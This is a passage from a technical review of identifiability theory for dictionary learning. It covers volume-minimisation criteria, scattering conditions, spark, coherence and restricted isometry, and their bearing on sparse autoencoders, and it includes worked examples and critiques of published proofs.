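| 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 | (0.29, 0.71) | Neither |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.39 | (0.17, 0.83) | Turned |

At t = 0.8, the axis corners lie inside the circle of radius √2, so both parts of the condition hold and the criterion selects the true basis. It does so without any data point in which only one feature is active, since none of the eight codes is at a corner of the diamond.

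At t = 1/√2, K still contains the required ball, and no basis can do better than the true one. But the axis corners of K° now lie on the circle, which violates the contact condition. The turned basis, whose matrix Hᵀ sends the sign vectors to exactly these corners, has the same volume as the true basis, so the data cannot determine which is the true one.

At t = 0.6, the axis corners are outside the circle, the hull no longer contains the ball, and the criterion selects the wrong basis. By this criterion, the turned basis is the best one available. Every permitted H transforms the square with corners (±1, ±1) into a parallelogram inside K°, and |det H| is the parallelogram's area divided by 4. The largest parallelogram must have its corners at corners of K°, so its area must be 4, 2/t or 2/t². At t = 0.6 these are 4, 3.33 and 5.56, and the turned basis gives 5.56.

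The fourth column of the table explains the preference, because the criterion picks whichever description is closer to sparse. In the turned basis, each of the eight codes again has one larger and one smaller entry, but the larger one is 1/(2t) instead of t. At t = 0.6, the true features are always active together at similar strengths, while the turned basis describes the same data with one strong feature and one weak one. More data of the same kind would not help, since repeating the eight codes leaves their hull unchanged.

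### Cubes and other polytopes

The proof for the cube is shorter because each row of H can be treated separately. If every entry of Hs lies between −1 and 1, then each row of H lies in K°. The scattering condition for the cube places K° inside the unit ball, so no row is longer than 1. By Hadamard's inequality, a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of its rows, with equality only when the rows are perpendicular. The contact condition then allows only rows with a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1.

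Hu and Huang use the same argument but bound the sum of the absolute values in each row of S, which covers one feature across all samples, whereas the diamond bounds the sum in each column. The points that must be scattered in the cube are then all the signed sums of the codes, such as s₁ − s₂ + s₃, rather than the codes themselves. *BLISS* (2026) builds on this version to identify a linear system with sparse inputs. In *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, Nguyen and Fu (2025) reuse the proof for the diamond at each point of a nonlinear model.

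With nonnegative codes, the origin is a corner of the nonnegative diamond, not an interior point, so the polar around it is unbounded. Tatli and Erdogan therefore measure vectors from the centre of the inscribed ellipsoid, (1/(d+1), …, 1/(d+1)). The ellipsoid is not a ball here, but the conclusion is slightly stronger because H must be a permutation without sign changes.

For a general polytope, the uniqueness of the largest inscribed ellipsoid E replaces the averaging step. The hull of the codes contains E, so H maps E to an ellipsoid that also lies in the polytope. If |det H| is at least 1, this image is at least as large as E, so it must be E, and |det H| = 1. The contact condition then implies that H maps the polytope's set of vertices to itself, so H must be a signed permutation by the symmetry test described earlier.

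The contact condition requires K° to meet the boundary of E° at every corner of the polytope's polar, which is possible only if the ellipsoid touches every facet of the polytope. The octagon K from the example with t = 0.8 fails this requirement because its largest ellipse, the circle of radius 0.71, does not reach the four sides at distance 0.8. If an analyst assumed this octagon as the polytope, it would pass the symmetry test, but no set of codes could satisfy the contact condition. The volume criterion would still recover the basis from codes at all eight corners, so the contact condition is sufficient but not necessary.

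When codes only have to be nonnegative, with no upper limit, proofs use cones instead of bounded hulls. The dual cone replaces the polar and contains all vectors whose inner product with every member of the cone is at least zero. Widening a cone narrows its dual, just as enlarging a ball shrinks its polar. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) uses these duals to study a stricter scattering condition for noisy data.

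### The largest simplex in the polar

Polarity can also change the optimisation problem itself. In *Dual Simplex Volume Maximization for Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, Abdolali, Barbarino and Gillis (2024) study the older problem of mixtures, in which the data lie in a simplex whose corners are the d atoms. They place the origin inside the data's hull and keep only the d − 1 dimensions in which the data vary. A simplex encloses the data exactly when its polar lies inside the polar of the data's hull. The polar of a simplex around the origin is another simplex, so the search for a small simplex around the data becomes a search for a large simplex inside a known polytope. Each corner θ of the new simplex only has to satisfy the linear constraints θ·y ≤ 1 for every data point y, although maximising the volume is still a nonconvex problem.

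The enclosing simplex with the smallest volume is not always the one whose polar has the largest volume, because a polar's volume depends on the position of the origin. On a line, the segments from −1 to 1 and from −0.1 to 1.9 both have length 2. Their polars run from −1 to 1 and from −10 to about 0.53, so their lengths are 2 and about 10.5. An enclosing simplex with a facet close to the origin has a very large polar, so it can have the largest polar without having the smallest volume. Abdolali and colleagues therefore prove recovery under three combinations of data and origin.

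If the data contain a pure example of every atom, their hull is the true simplex. Any origin inside the hull then works, because nothing inside the simplex's polar can be larger than the polar itself.

If the codes are only sufficiently scattered in the simplex, the theorem requires the origin to be the average of the true atoms. The proof resembles the one for the diamond. A linear change of coordinates makes the true simplex regular, and scattering confines the polar of the data's hull to a ball. The largest simplices in a ball are the regular ones, which are rotations of one another and have the same volume. The contact condition rules out all but one.

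The remaining theorem covers cases between these two. For a number η between 0 and 1, it requires the codes' hull to contain every mixture in which no atom's share exceeds η + (1−η)(2/d). The origin is also a mixture of the atoms, and the theorem guarantees recovery if each atom's share in it is positive and below half that limit. With three atoms and η = 1/2, for example, the hull must contain all mixtures with shares up to 0.83, and the origin's shares must be below 0.42. At η = 1, the origin's shares must be below 1/2, although the result for pure examples has no such requirement. Abdolali and colleagues conjecture that their bound can be improved.

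An analyst does not know the average of the true atoms in advance, but Abdolali and colleagues prove that when the codes are sufficiently scattered, the maximum simplex volume is smallest only when the origin is at that average. The maximum is also a convex function of the origin. The problem is then to find the origin that minimises this maximum. Their algorithm alternates between fitting a simplex and moving the origin to the average of the estimated atoms, and needs fewer than ten moves on average. *The Polarity Process for the Maximum-Volume Inscribed Ellipsoid Problem* (2026) computes inscribed ellipsoids in a related way, by finding the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the polar around each successive trial centre.

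### Tests of the dual method

Abdolali and colleagues compared the algorithm with six others on simulated mixtures of three to five atoms, with 30 points on each facet of the true simplex and 10 inside it. Without noise, the dual method was as accurate as an older method that lists all facets of the data's hull and fits the largest ellipsoid inside them, and it was much faster. The dual method failed at low purity, where the codes are not sufficiently scattered and a wrong simplex with a smaller volume also encloses the data, as in the eight-point example at t = 0.6. A third method, which searches for facets that contain as many data points as possible, recovered the atoms at every level of purity, so a criterion other than volume can sometimes identify a basis when volume cannot.

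The facet-counting method remained the most accurate when there was little noise, but it depends on points lying exactly on flat sides, and noise moves them off. At higher noise levels, the dual method was the most accurate. With four atoms and the most noise, the dual method took 1.4 seconds on average, compared with 143 seconds for facet counting.

The researchers compared the estimated atoms with reference spectra for two hyperspectral images, using a measure of angle on which 0 is a perfect match. On the Jasper Ridge image, the dual method scored 3.74, facet counting 4.82 and a smallest-simplex method 6.03. On the Samson image, the dual method only narrowly beat the smallest-simplex method, 2.50 to 2.58. The researchers set the weight on noise separately for each image and left an automatic rule to future work.

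More surprisingly, the dual method had the highest reconstruction error of the five methods compared on Samson, even though its atoms were the most accurate. Its error was 5.8%, compared with 2.7% for the smallest-simplex method. An analyst without reference spectra who chose the method with the lowest error would therefore have missed the most accurate atoms.

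## How do patterns of zeros pin down a basis?

By looking for flat sides that hold many data points, the facet-counting method recovered atoms where the volume criterion failed. A similar idea works for data that do not lie in a simplex, and it needs no limit on the size of the codes. When some entries of a code are zero, the data point lies in the subspace that the remaining atoms span. With enough data points, these subspaces determine the atoms.

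### Atoms as intersections of planes

Take three atoms a₁, a₂ and a₃ in three-dimensional space, not all in one plane through the origin, and suppose that at most two features are active at once. Every data point then lies on one of three planes, each containing the origin and two of the atoms. The plane of a₁ and a₂ meets the plane of a₁ and a₃ in the line through the origin and a₁. The other two pairs of planes meet in the corresponding lines for a₂ and a₃. The three planes therefore determine every atom up to its length and sign.

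The analyst does not know which points share a plane. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2019) shows that nine points may or may not be enough to determine the three planes, depending on how the points are distributed. Suppose that four points lie on the first plane, three on the second and two on the third, that no point lies on two planes, and that no two points lie on the same line through the origin. If a set of three planes leaves out the first plane, each plane in the set meets the first in a line through the origin and so contains at most one of its four points. The set therefore misses at least one point, which means that any three planes covering all nine points must include the first plane. That leaves two planes to cover the three points on the second plane, so by the same argument the second plane must be included too. The last two points then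 determine the third.

Three data points on each plane may not be enough to determine the basis. A second set of three planes can cross the first in nine lines, one for each pair of planes from different sets. If one data point lies on each line, both sets of planes cover all nine points, so two different dictionaries describe every point with at most two active features. Cohen and Gillis used this example to refute a 2005 theorem, which implied that three points on each plane always suffice. However, random points on the true planes would almost never line up this way.

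### Features that occur together

Intersections isolate an atom only if its feature appears in varied company. Suppose that every text that mentions a leash also mentions a dog. Every subspace in the data that contains the leash atom then contains the dog atom as well, so intersecting these subspaces never narrows them down to a single line. If the only rule is that at most q features may be active, the data cannot distinguish the leash atom from the sum of the two atoms, because

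s_dog a_dog + s_leash a_leash = (s_dog − s_leash) a_dog + s_leash (a_dog + a_leash).

The new codes have no more nonzero entries than the old ones, because the dog feature was already active whenever the leash feature was. More data of the same kind would not help. The dog atom may still be recoverable if dogs sometimes appear without leashes. If the two features always occur together, neither atom can be recovered, because any two independent directions in their plane fit equally well.

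*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) calls the requirement the singleton intersection property: for each feature, the supports that contain it have no other feature in common. A few supports can be enough. For example, if 100 features are arranged in a 10 × 10 grid, the ten rows and ten columns have the property, because each feature is the only one shared by its row and column. These 20 supports are among about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features out of 100. The paper's theorem still needs an enormous number of samples for each support, because a rival dictionary might use any of the 17 trillion possible supports.

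They also prove that, given enough samples, the atoms of any dictionary that reproduces every data point to within a small error differ from the true ones by at most a fixed multiple of that error, after reordering and rescaling. An analyst who fits too many atoms still recovers most of the true ones. In the grid example, the analyst would miss at most one true atom for each surplus atom, so a fitted dictionary of 105 atoms would contain at least 95 of the 100 true ones.

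### Spark and the number of samples

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. *Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary* (2013) gives the basic rule that a code with fewer nonzero entries than half the spark is the unique sparsest code for its data point. If two different codes with at most q nonzero entries each produced the same data point, their difference would have at most 2q nonzero entries. It would therefore give a linear dependence among at most 2q atoms, which is impossible if 2q is below the spark. The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from the earlier example have spark 3, so the rule covers only codes with one active feature.

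Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved an early uniqueness theorem for unknown dictionaries in 2006. It requires that q be less than half the spark, and that every subspace spanned by q atoms contain at least q + 1 data points, any q of which are linearly independent. Any q independent points span some q-dimensional subspace, so it takes one more point to distinguish a subspace spanned by atoms. An analyst could test every group of q + 1 points and keep the groups that fit in q dimensions. This works only if no other group fits by accident, which the theorem also assumes. Cohen and Gillis object that this assumption nearly amounts to assuming uniqueness.

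Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume nothing about the rival fit except that its dictionary has d atoms and its codes have at most q nonzero entries. Their proof puts q × C(d, q) data points in each subspace spanned by q true atoms, where C(d, q) is the number of ways to choose q atoms out of d. The rival dictionary has only C(d, q) supports, so at least q of these points must share a support. Those q points span the true subspace, so q of the rival's atoms must span it too. Once all the subspaces match, a combinatorial lemma shows that the atoms match up to order and scale.

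This argument uses q × C(d, q)² data points. If the codes are random, Hillar and Sommer need only q + 1 data points for each support, or (q + 1) × C(d, q) in total. Even this number is impractical for most values of d and q.

For complete dictionaries, Cohen and Gillis avoid the combinatorial count by using only d subspaces, called hyperplanes, each of which contains all the atoms but one. The hyperplane without atom j contains every data point in which feature j is absent, so a point with q active features lies on d − q hyperplanes. Suppose that N data points lie on one true hyperplane, any d − 1 of them linearly independent, and that a rival dictionary lacks this hyperplane. Each of the rival's d hyperplanes can then contain at most d − 2 of the points. But every point must lie on at least d − q of the rival's hyperplanes, so

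N(d − q) ≤ d(d − 2).

If N is any larger, every valid dictionary must share the hyperplane. Applying this to all d hyperplanes takes on the order of d³/(d − q)² data points. When a fixed share of the code entries is zero, this number grows in proportion to d.

| Features, d | Active at once, q | Random codes in Hillar and Sommer's theorem | Fewest points that could meet Cohen and Gillis's condition |
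|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 10 | 3 | 480 | 18 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 122 |
| 100 | 90 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 9,810 |

The last column comes from counting alone, but the points must also be well spread over the hyperplanes. When only one entry of each code is zero, the condition is close to the best possible, because Cohen and Gillis construct d³ − 2d² data points that two different dictionaries fit, and their theorem needs only d more points.

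Cohen and Gillis's theorem assumes data without noise. A strict cap on nonzero entries is also fragile, because a single data point with a dense code violates it.

### Why ℓ1 guarantees were local

The usual alternative to a cap is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. The standard method looks for the exact fit whose codes have the smallest total ℓ1 norm. It limits each atom's length to 1, because arbitrarily long atoms would allow arbitrarily small codes. This method tolerates some dense codes, and its guarantees typically hold with only about d log d samples.

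Hu and Huang point out, however, that most of those guarantees were local. These guarantees rule out a lower total for any basis close to the true one, but a very different basis might still have one. The limit on atom lengths makes distant bases hard to compare. Under a change of basis W, the new atoms are the columns of AW⁻¹, and their lengths depend on the angles between the true atoms as well as on W. Earlier proofs usually considered small changes of basis and assumed that the atoms were nearly perpendicular.

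Volume is easier to compare because |det(AW⁻¹)| = |det A| / |det W|, so the true dictionary contributes the same factor, |det A|, to every comparison, whatever the angles between its atoms.

### Hu and Huang's theorem

Hu and Huang combine the ℓ1 norm with the volume criterion. For a complete dictionary, they solve

minimise |det A| subject to X = AS and every row of S having ℓ1 norm at most 1.

The limit on rows only fixes each feature's scale, which is arbitrary, whereas the diamond's limit on columns is an assumption about the data. Hu and Huang require the true dictionary to be invertible but do not restrict the angles between its atoms.

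To state the condition on the codes, we rescale the true codes so that every row has ℓ1 norm 1, then form all the signed sums ±s₁ ± s₂ ± … ± s_n of the n codes. Each entry of such a sum is at most 1 in absolute value, so the sums all lie in the cube. The codes are sufficiently scattered if the convex hull of these sums contains the unit ball and the hull's boundary touches the ball only at the points at distance 1 from the origin along the coordinate axes.

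Let a rival fit have codes WS, and let w be a row of W. The ℓ1 norm of the rival feature wᵀS is the maximum of w·y over all the signed sums y, so the limit on this norm puts w in the polar of their convex hull. The rest of the proof is the same as for the cube. No row of W is longer than 1, so Hadamard's inequality gives |det W| ≤ 1, with equality only when W is a signed permutation. The proof does not require W to be close to the identity, so the result is global.

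*BLISS* restates the condition as an inequality. For any list of weights v, the blend of features with those weights must satisfy

‖v₁(row 1) + … + v_d(row d)‖₁ ≥ ‖v‖,

with equality only when at most one weight is nonzero. A blend whose weights have length 1 must therefore have a larger ℓ1 norm than any single true feature.

Zeros help because the condition can fail without them. Suppose that, over four samples, feature 1 has the values (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and feature 2 has the values (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). Subtracting a tenth of feature 2 from feature 1 gives (0.24, 0.23, 0.22, 0.21), which has ℓ1 norm 0.9. The weights (1, −0.1) have length just over 1, so the condition fails, and the blend scores better under the criterion than the true feature.

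Now suppose that feature 1 has the values (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so it is absent from the last two samples. The same subtraction gives (0.49, 0.48, −0.03, −0.04), and the norm rises to 1.04. Adding a tenth of feature 2 instead raises it to 1.10. Mixing in another feature can partly cancel feature 1 where it is active, but any mixing adds to the norm where feature 1 is zero, because there is nothing to cancel.

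Hu and Huang estimate how many zeros each feature needs. For the hull to contain the unit vector along axis j, some combination of the codes, with coefficients between −1 and 1, must equal that vector. Since row j has ℓ1 norm 1, every sample in which feature j is active must have a coefficient of 1 or −1, matching the sign of the feature. The other coefficients are free, and they must be chosen so that the other d − 1 features cancel. That generally takes at least d − 1 free coefficients, so each feature must be absent from at least d − 1 samples.

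### Random codes

Hu and Huang also ask how often random codes meet the condition. In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, each code entry is independently nonzero with probability p, and the nonzero entries have a standard normal distribution. They state that the probability of failure is at most

4 exp(d log d − np(1 − p)).

With 100 features and p = 0.1, a code has ten nonzero entries on average. The bound is above 1, and so is uninformative, until n reaches roughly 5,100. It then falls quickly, to about 0.2% at n = 5,200. Hillar and Sommer's count for ten active features out of 100 was 190 trillion.

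To test recovery, Hu and Huang generated data from random dictionaries and applied an algorithm that alternates between updating the inverse of the dictionary and bringing the codes back within their ℓ1 limit. The optimisation problem is not convex, so the algorithm could have stopped at a poor solution. But in 100 trials with 20 features, 1,000 samples and p = 0.5, it reached the true optimum every time, usually within seconds.

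They then compared it with three earlier methods that assume perpendicular atoms. None of the three ever recovered a general dictionary exactly. The table gives the results for perpendicular atoms, again with 20 features and 1,000 samples. Of the three, only the alternating direction method reached the required accuracy in any run.

| Probability p that an entry is nonzero | Volume method | Alternating direction method |
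|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

The volume method also recovered larger dictionaries. At p = 0.5, it recovered 80% of those with 50 atoms, while the alternating direction method recovered none with 20 or more atoms.

The last row of the table contradicts the bound. At p = 0.9, the formula gives a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, yet the method never succeeded. A rough calculation suggests that the problem is the criterion rather than the algorithm. Each feature is absent from only about 100 of the 1,000 samples. Over those samples, a unit-length blend of the other 19 features has a total absolute value of about 76, so mixing it in adds about 76 to the norm per unit. Over the other 900 samples, the worst such blend can reduce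 the norm by about 124 per unit. Mixing it in therefore lowers the total norm, and a blended basis scores better on the criterion than the true one.

The published proof also contains an error. Its last step chooses a parameter small enough to keep a factor below 1 − p, but the inequality needs that factor to be at least 1 − p. The growth rate of d log d agrees with the earlier local results, but the constant and the figure of 5,100 are unreliable. *Improved Identifiability and Sample Complexity Analysis of Complete Dictionary Learning*, by Sun and Huang, extends the theorem to complex numbers and to many other distributions of the nonzero entries. Its bound contains an unspecified constant, so it does not give a numerical threshold.

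### Sparse inputs to a changing system

*BLISS* extends the theorem to time series. In a linear dynamical system, the state at each step is a fixed matrix F times the previous state, plus A times an input. An analyst observes the states but not the inputs, which are sparse. If F were known, subtracting its contribution would leave an ordinary dictionary learning problem. When F is unknown, a candidate input can mix in past states as well as other inputs, so the true inputs must meet a stricter condition. Adding past states to a blend of inputs must never bring the blend's norm below the length of its weight vector, and adding them to a single true input must always raise that input's norm. Under this condition, minimising the volume of A recovers F exactly, and A and the inputs up to order and scale.

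In simulations with 100 state variables and 25 inputs, recovery switched abruptly from success to failure as the inputs became denser or the record got shorter. Recovery was easier when F was known. *BLISS* does not establish how many time steps the condition requires.

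## What changes when there are more features than dimensions?

Hu and Huang's theorem needs a complete dictionary, but researchers usually fit SAEs with many more atoms than dimensions. An overcomplete dictionary is harder to identify, and the codes may be undetermined even after the dictionary is identified.

### Codes that shift without changing the data

The null space of A is the set of vectors b with Ab = 0. Adding such a vector to a code leaves the data point unchanged. When the atoms are linearly independent, the null space contains only zero, but an overcomplete dictionary has a null space of at least d − m dimensions. With 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, a code can shift in at least 126,976 independent directions without changing the data point.

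In the earlier example with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the two codes for the point (2, 2) differ by (2, 2, −2), which is in the null space.

Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, write the two ambiguities together as

X = AS = (AW⁻¹)(W(S + B)), where AB = 0.

The matrix W is the familiar change of basis, and B is the shift within the null space.

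Sparsity can rule out such shifts. The spark rule from the previous section says that codes with at most q nonzero entries are unique if the spark exceeds 2q. The spark is usually intractable to compute, so researchers look for other properties that guarantee it is large enough.

### Coherence and restricted isometry

The coherence μ of a dictionary with unit-length atoms is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It is 0 for perpendicular atoms and 1 if two atoms are parallel. Codes with q nonzero entries are unique if

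q < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

To see why, suppose that a nontrivial combination of 2q atoms adds up to zero, and let c be its largest coefficient in absolute value. When we take the inner product of this sum with the atom whose coefficient is c, the other 2q − 1 terms must cancel c. Each contributes at most μ|c| in absolute value, so (2q − 1)μ must be at least 1, which the condition rules out.

Coherence is easy to compute, but it depends on the worst pair of atoms. A single pair with an inner product of 0.5 reduces the guarantee to one active feature. Even for the best possible dictionary, μ is at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))), which is known as the Welch bound. For 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.015, so coherence can never guarantee unique codes with more than 33 active features. In general, the limit grows only with √m. Learned dictionaries can fall well short of this best case.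 Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, found that a classical dictionary learning algorithm produced highly coherent dictionaries by default.

The restricted isometry property considers groups of atoms instead of pairs. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, define δ_k as the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_k)‖s‖² ≤ ‖As‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖s‖²

holds for every code s with at most k nonzero entries. If δ_2q is below 1, A cannot send a nonzero code with 2q nonzero entries to zero, so codes with q nonzero entries are unique.

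Finding the unique sparse code could still require searching all supports. Candes and Tao therefore prove a second result under a stricter condition, which holds whenever δ_q + δ_2q + δ_3q is below 1/4. Under this condition, the true code has the smallest ℓ1 norm of all codes that fit the data point, so a standard linear program finds it.

Random dictionaries have the property with high probability once m reaches some constant times q log(d/q). If that constant were 1, a random dictionary with 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions would allow about 800 active features. The proven constants are much worse. For random dictionaries with twice as many atoms as dimensions, Candes and Tao prove recovery when at most 0.023% of the features are active, or fewer than two out of 8,192. They call their numerical bounds overly pessimistic, and in their experiments recovery worked up to about 17%.

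A trained network's dictionary isn't random, so these results don't automatically apply to it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one must check each network for the required property. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead restricts the SAE's decoder so that, under its theorem's assumptions, every sufficiently sparse code is the unique sparsest explanation of its activation. Nelson and colleagues use an isometry condition that depends on the data.

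### Known and learned dictionaries

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, measured how much knowing the dictionary affects feature recovery. They generated sparse codes, mixed them with a random overcomplete dictionary, and withheld some combinations of features from the training data. They scored recovery by the correlation between recovered and true features, where 1 is perfect.

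An iterative algorithm that searches for a good code with a small ℓ1 norm was given the true dictionary. With up to 10,000 features, it scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on the withheld ones. When it also had to learn the dictionary, its score fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and ten active at once, a thousand samples were enough to raise the score from about 0.5 to 0.98.

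SAEs also learned poor dictionaries, with many atoms pointing in the wrong directions. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the iterative algorithm did not meaningfully improve recovery. So in these simulations, the null-space ambiguity was manageable, and the unknown dictionary was the main obstacle.

### A volume criterion for overcomplete dictionaries

The combinatorial theorems from the previous section cover overcomplete dictionaries, but they need enormous samples. Sun and Huang try to avoid this by extending the volume criterion. The determinant of AᵀA is zero for an overcomplete dictionary, so they use det(AAᵀ), which is positive as long as the rows of A are linearly independent. Writing r_c for the ℓ1 norm of row c of S, they solve

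minimise ½ log det(AAᵀ) + max Σ w_c r_c subject to X = AS,

where the maximum is over all weights w₁, …, w_d whose squares sum to m. The largest weights go to the features with the largest row norms, and the maximum equals √m times √(r₁² + … + r_d²).

Dividing all atoms by t > 1 and multiplying all codes by t lowers the first term by m log t but multiplies the second by t. The second term always equals m at the optimum, so the squared row norms of an optimal fit sum to m. The number of atoms d is fixed in advance, so the criterion does not compare dictionaries of different sizes, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) does for SAEs.

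The proof follows the one for the diamond, with an extra matrix to account for the missing dimensions. Let Q be a d × m matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the rows of A. Let ℓ_c be the length of q_c, the c-th row of Q. The squared lengths sum to m. If A is complete, every ℓ_c is 1. A smaller ℓ_c means that other atoms partly cover the direction of atom c. The atoms and codes can always be rescaled so that r_c = ℓ_c for the true fit.

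1. Any rival fit has codes S′ = WS + B, where the rows of B are perpendicular to the rows of S, and a dictionary A′ with A′W = A.
2. The scattering condition says that for every unit vector p, some combination of the true codes, with coefficients between −1 and 1, equals Qp. Ignoring B for the moment, this means that the ℓ1 norm of each row of S′ is at least the length of the matching row of WQ.
3. The squared row norms of an optimal rival sum to m, so the squared entries of WQ sum to at most m. The inequality between geometric and arithmetic means then gives det(QᵀWᵀWQ) ≤ 1.
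4. Since det(A′A′ᵀ) is at least det(AAᵀ)/det(QᵀWᵀWQ), the rival's volume is no smaller than the true one. The second term of the criterion is m for both fits, so the rival cannot do better.
5. A contact condition is meant to leave only signed permutations as ties.

The published proof includes the claim that B leaves the row norms of an optimal fit unchanged, but the derivation omits the requirement that A′B = 0, without which the claim is false. For example, the row (2, 1) has ℓ1 norm 3, but adding the perpendicular vector (0.5, −1) gives (2.5, 0), which has norm 2.5.

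### Three features in two dimensions

The scattering condition is a bigger problem. Sun and Huang rescale each row of S to ℓ1 norm 1 and form the hull of all signed sums of the codes, as Hu and Huang did. This hull lies in the cube and must contain every vector with entries q_c·p/ℓ_c, for every possible Q and every unit vector p.

Sun and Huang illustrate the condition for three features. For a 3 × 3 dictionary, the required vectors form the unit ball, which touches the cube only at the centres of its six faces. For a 2 × 3 dictionary, the vectors form a larger body, which meets each face in a circle of radius 1. Sun and Huang describe the new condition as slightly stronger than the old one.

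But a circle of radius 1 on a face of this cube reaches the midpoints of the face's edges, so the hull must contain both (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). A signed sum has first entry 1 only if the coefficient has the same sign as feature 1 in every sample where feature 1 is active. Wherever feature 2 is active, the coefficient must also match its sign to give (1, 1, 0) and have the opposite sign to give (1, −1, 0). If both features were active in the same sample, their signs would have to be both equal and opposite. So features 1 and 2 can never be active together, and the same argument applies to every other pair.

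The same thing happens in higher dimensions whenever d is greater than m. Two rows of Q can then lie along the same axis while m − 1 others cover the remaining axes, so the required body contains vectors with 1 in any one position, ±1 in any other, and zeros elsewhere. This cannot happen in a complete dictionary, because the rows of Q are perpendicular.

The theorem therefore covers an overcomplete dictionary only if each data point has at most one active feature. In that case it is hardly needed, because every nonzero data point is a multiple of one atom, so an analyst can identify the atoms directly from the data. The condition excludes the kind of superposition that SAEs are meant to separate, in which several features are active at once.

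### From the dictionary to the codes

Sun and Huang's theorem covers only the identification of the dictionary A. A corollary extends it to the codes S, on the further assumption that every code has at most q nonzero entries and that ℓ1 minimisation with the true dictionary, suitably rescaled, recovers every such code exactly. Once A is fixed, the criterion reduces to this minimisation, so it returns the true codes.

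The extra assumption would matter for any theorem that allowed several active features. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the true code of the point (2, 2) is (2, 2, 0). This code has an ℓ1 norm of 4, but the code (0, 0, 2) represents the same point with a norm of 2. Rescaling the third atom to unit length raises the smaller norm only to 2.83. An analyst who knew the dictionary perfectly and minimised the ℓ1 norm would therefore conclude that only the third feature was active. The restricted isometry results of Candes and Tao are one way to establish the assumption for a particular dictionary.

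### The claimed number of samples

Sun and Huang also claim that random sparse codes meet the scattering condition with high probability once n is of order (d²/m) log(d²/m). For 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 6 × 10⁷ samples before constants, fewer than typical SAE training sets contain. The displayed bound on the probability of failure is

4 exp((d/2) log(d²/m) − nq²m/d³).

The paper is inconsistent about q. Its formula for the random codes sets q entries to zero and draws the others from a normal distribution. But the introduction describes codes with at most q nonzero entries, and in the proof each entry is nonzero with probability q/d. The formula is evidently a mistake, and q is the number of active features.

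With q = 128, the bound falls below 4 only at about 3 × 10¹³ samples, roughly 500,000 times the headline figure. The stated order treats q/d as a constant, but here only one feature in a thousand is active, and the bound depends on the square of that fraction.

Neither figure is reliable, however, because the claim contradicts the scattering condition. If each random code has two or more active features, every pair of features will eventually occur together, and the condition will then fail. More samples therefore make failure more likely. The proof has at least one identifiable error. It requires a positive number smaller than a quantity described as "obviously positive", but that quantity contains the factor (m/d)^(1/4) − 1, which is negative for every overcomplete dictionary.

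This problem does not affect the combinatorial results. For random codes, Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires q + 1 data points for each possible support, or about 10⁴⁴¹ in total for the same d and q. Valentin and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of samples needed for noisy data with Gaussian features. It grows in proportion to d², which is about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ here, and in inverse proportion to the signal-to-noise ratio.

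### An algorithm that works outside the theorem

To apply the criterion, Sun and Huang replace the exact fit with a heavy penalty on reconstruction error and alternate between two updates. The first takes a small gradient step on the dictionary. The second does the same for the codes, then shrinks every entry towards zero by an amount that depends on its row's weight, so that small entries become exactly zero. The problem is nonconvex and NP-hard, and they do not guarantee that the algorithm reaches the global optimum.

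The experiment used one problem size, with 20 atoms in 10 dimensions, 5 active features per code and 200 samples. The dictionary and codes were random, and there was no noise. After matching the atoms and rescaling them to unit length, the total squared error was about 10⁻⁸ over multiple runs, so recovery was essentially perfect.

The theorem cannot explain this success. With five active features per code, an average pair of features occurs together in about ten of the 200 samples, but the scattering condition allows none. The displayed probability bound is also uninformative until n reaches about 1,200. The criterion may well identify overcomplete dictionaries under some weaker condition, but proving this would require finding that condition. A test with 20 atoms also gives little indication of what happens with 131,072.

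## Does the argument survive when features act nonlinearly?

The proofs so far assume that every data point is a weighted sum of atoms. If features can combine in other ways, the model becomes

x = f(s),

where s lists the values of the d latent features, x lists the m observed variables, and f is an unknown smooth function that never sends two codes to the same data point. In the linear case, f(s) = As. In general, a feature has no fixed direction, because a small increase in it moves the data point in a direction that depends on the current values of all the features. These directions are the columns of the Jacobian J(s). Its entry in row i and column j, ∂xᵢ/∂sⱼ, is the rate at which observed variable i responds to feature j.

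When f is unknown, no data can distinguish a feature from, say, its exponential. A theorem can therefore prove at most that the features are recoverable up to their order and an invertible function applied to each one separately.

### Why independent features are no longer enough

Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the linear method's assumption that the features are statistically independent but allows a general f. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the features are then no longer identifiable, because any two variables can be turned into independent ones. Darmois's 1952 method keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with its conditional rank, the probability that another data point with the same x₁ has a smaller x₂. The rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁.

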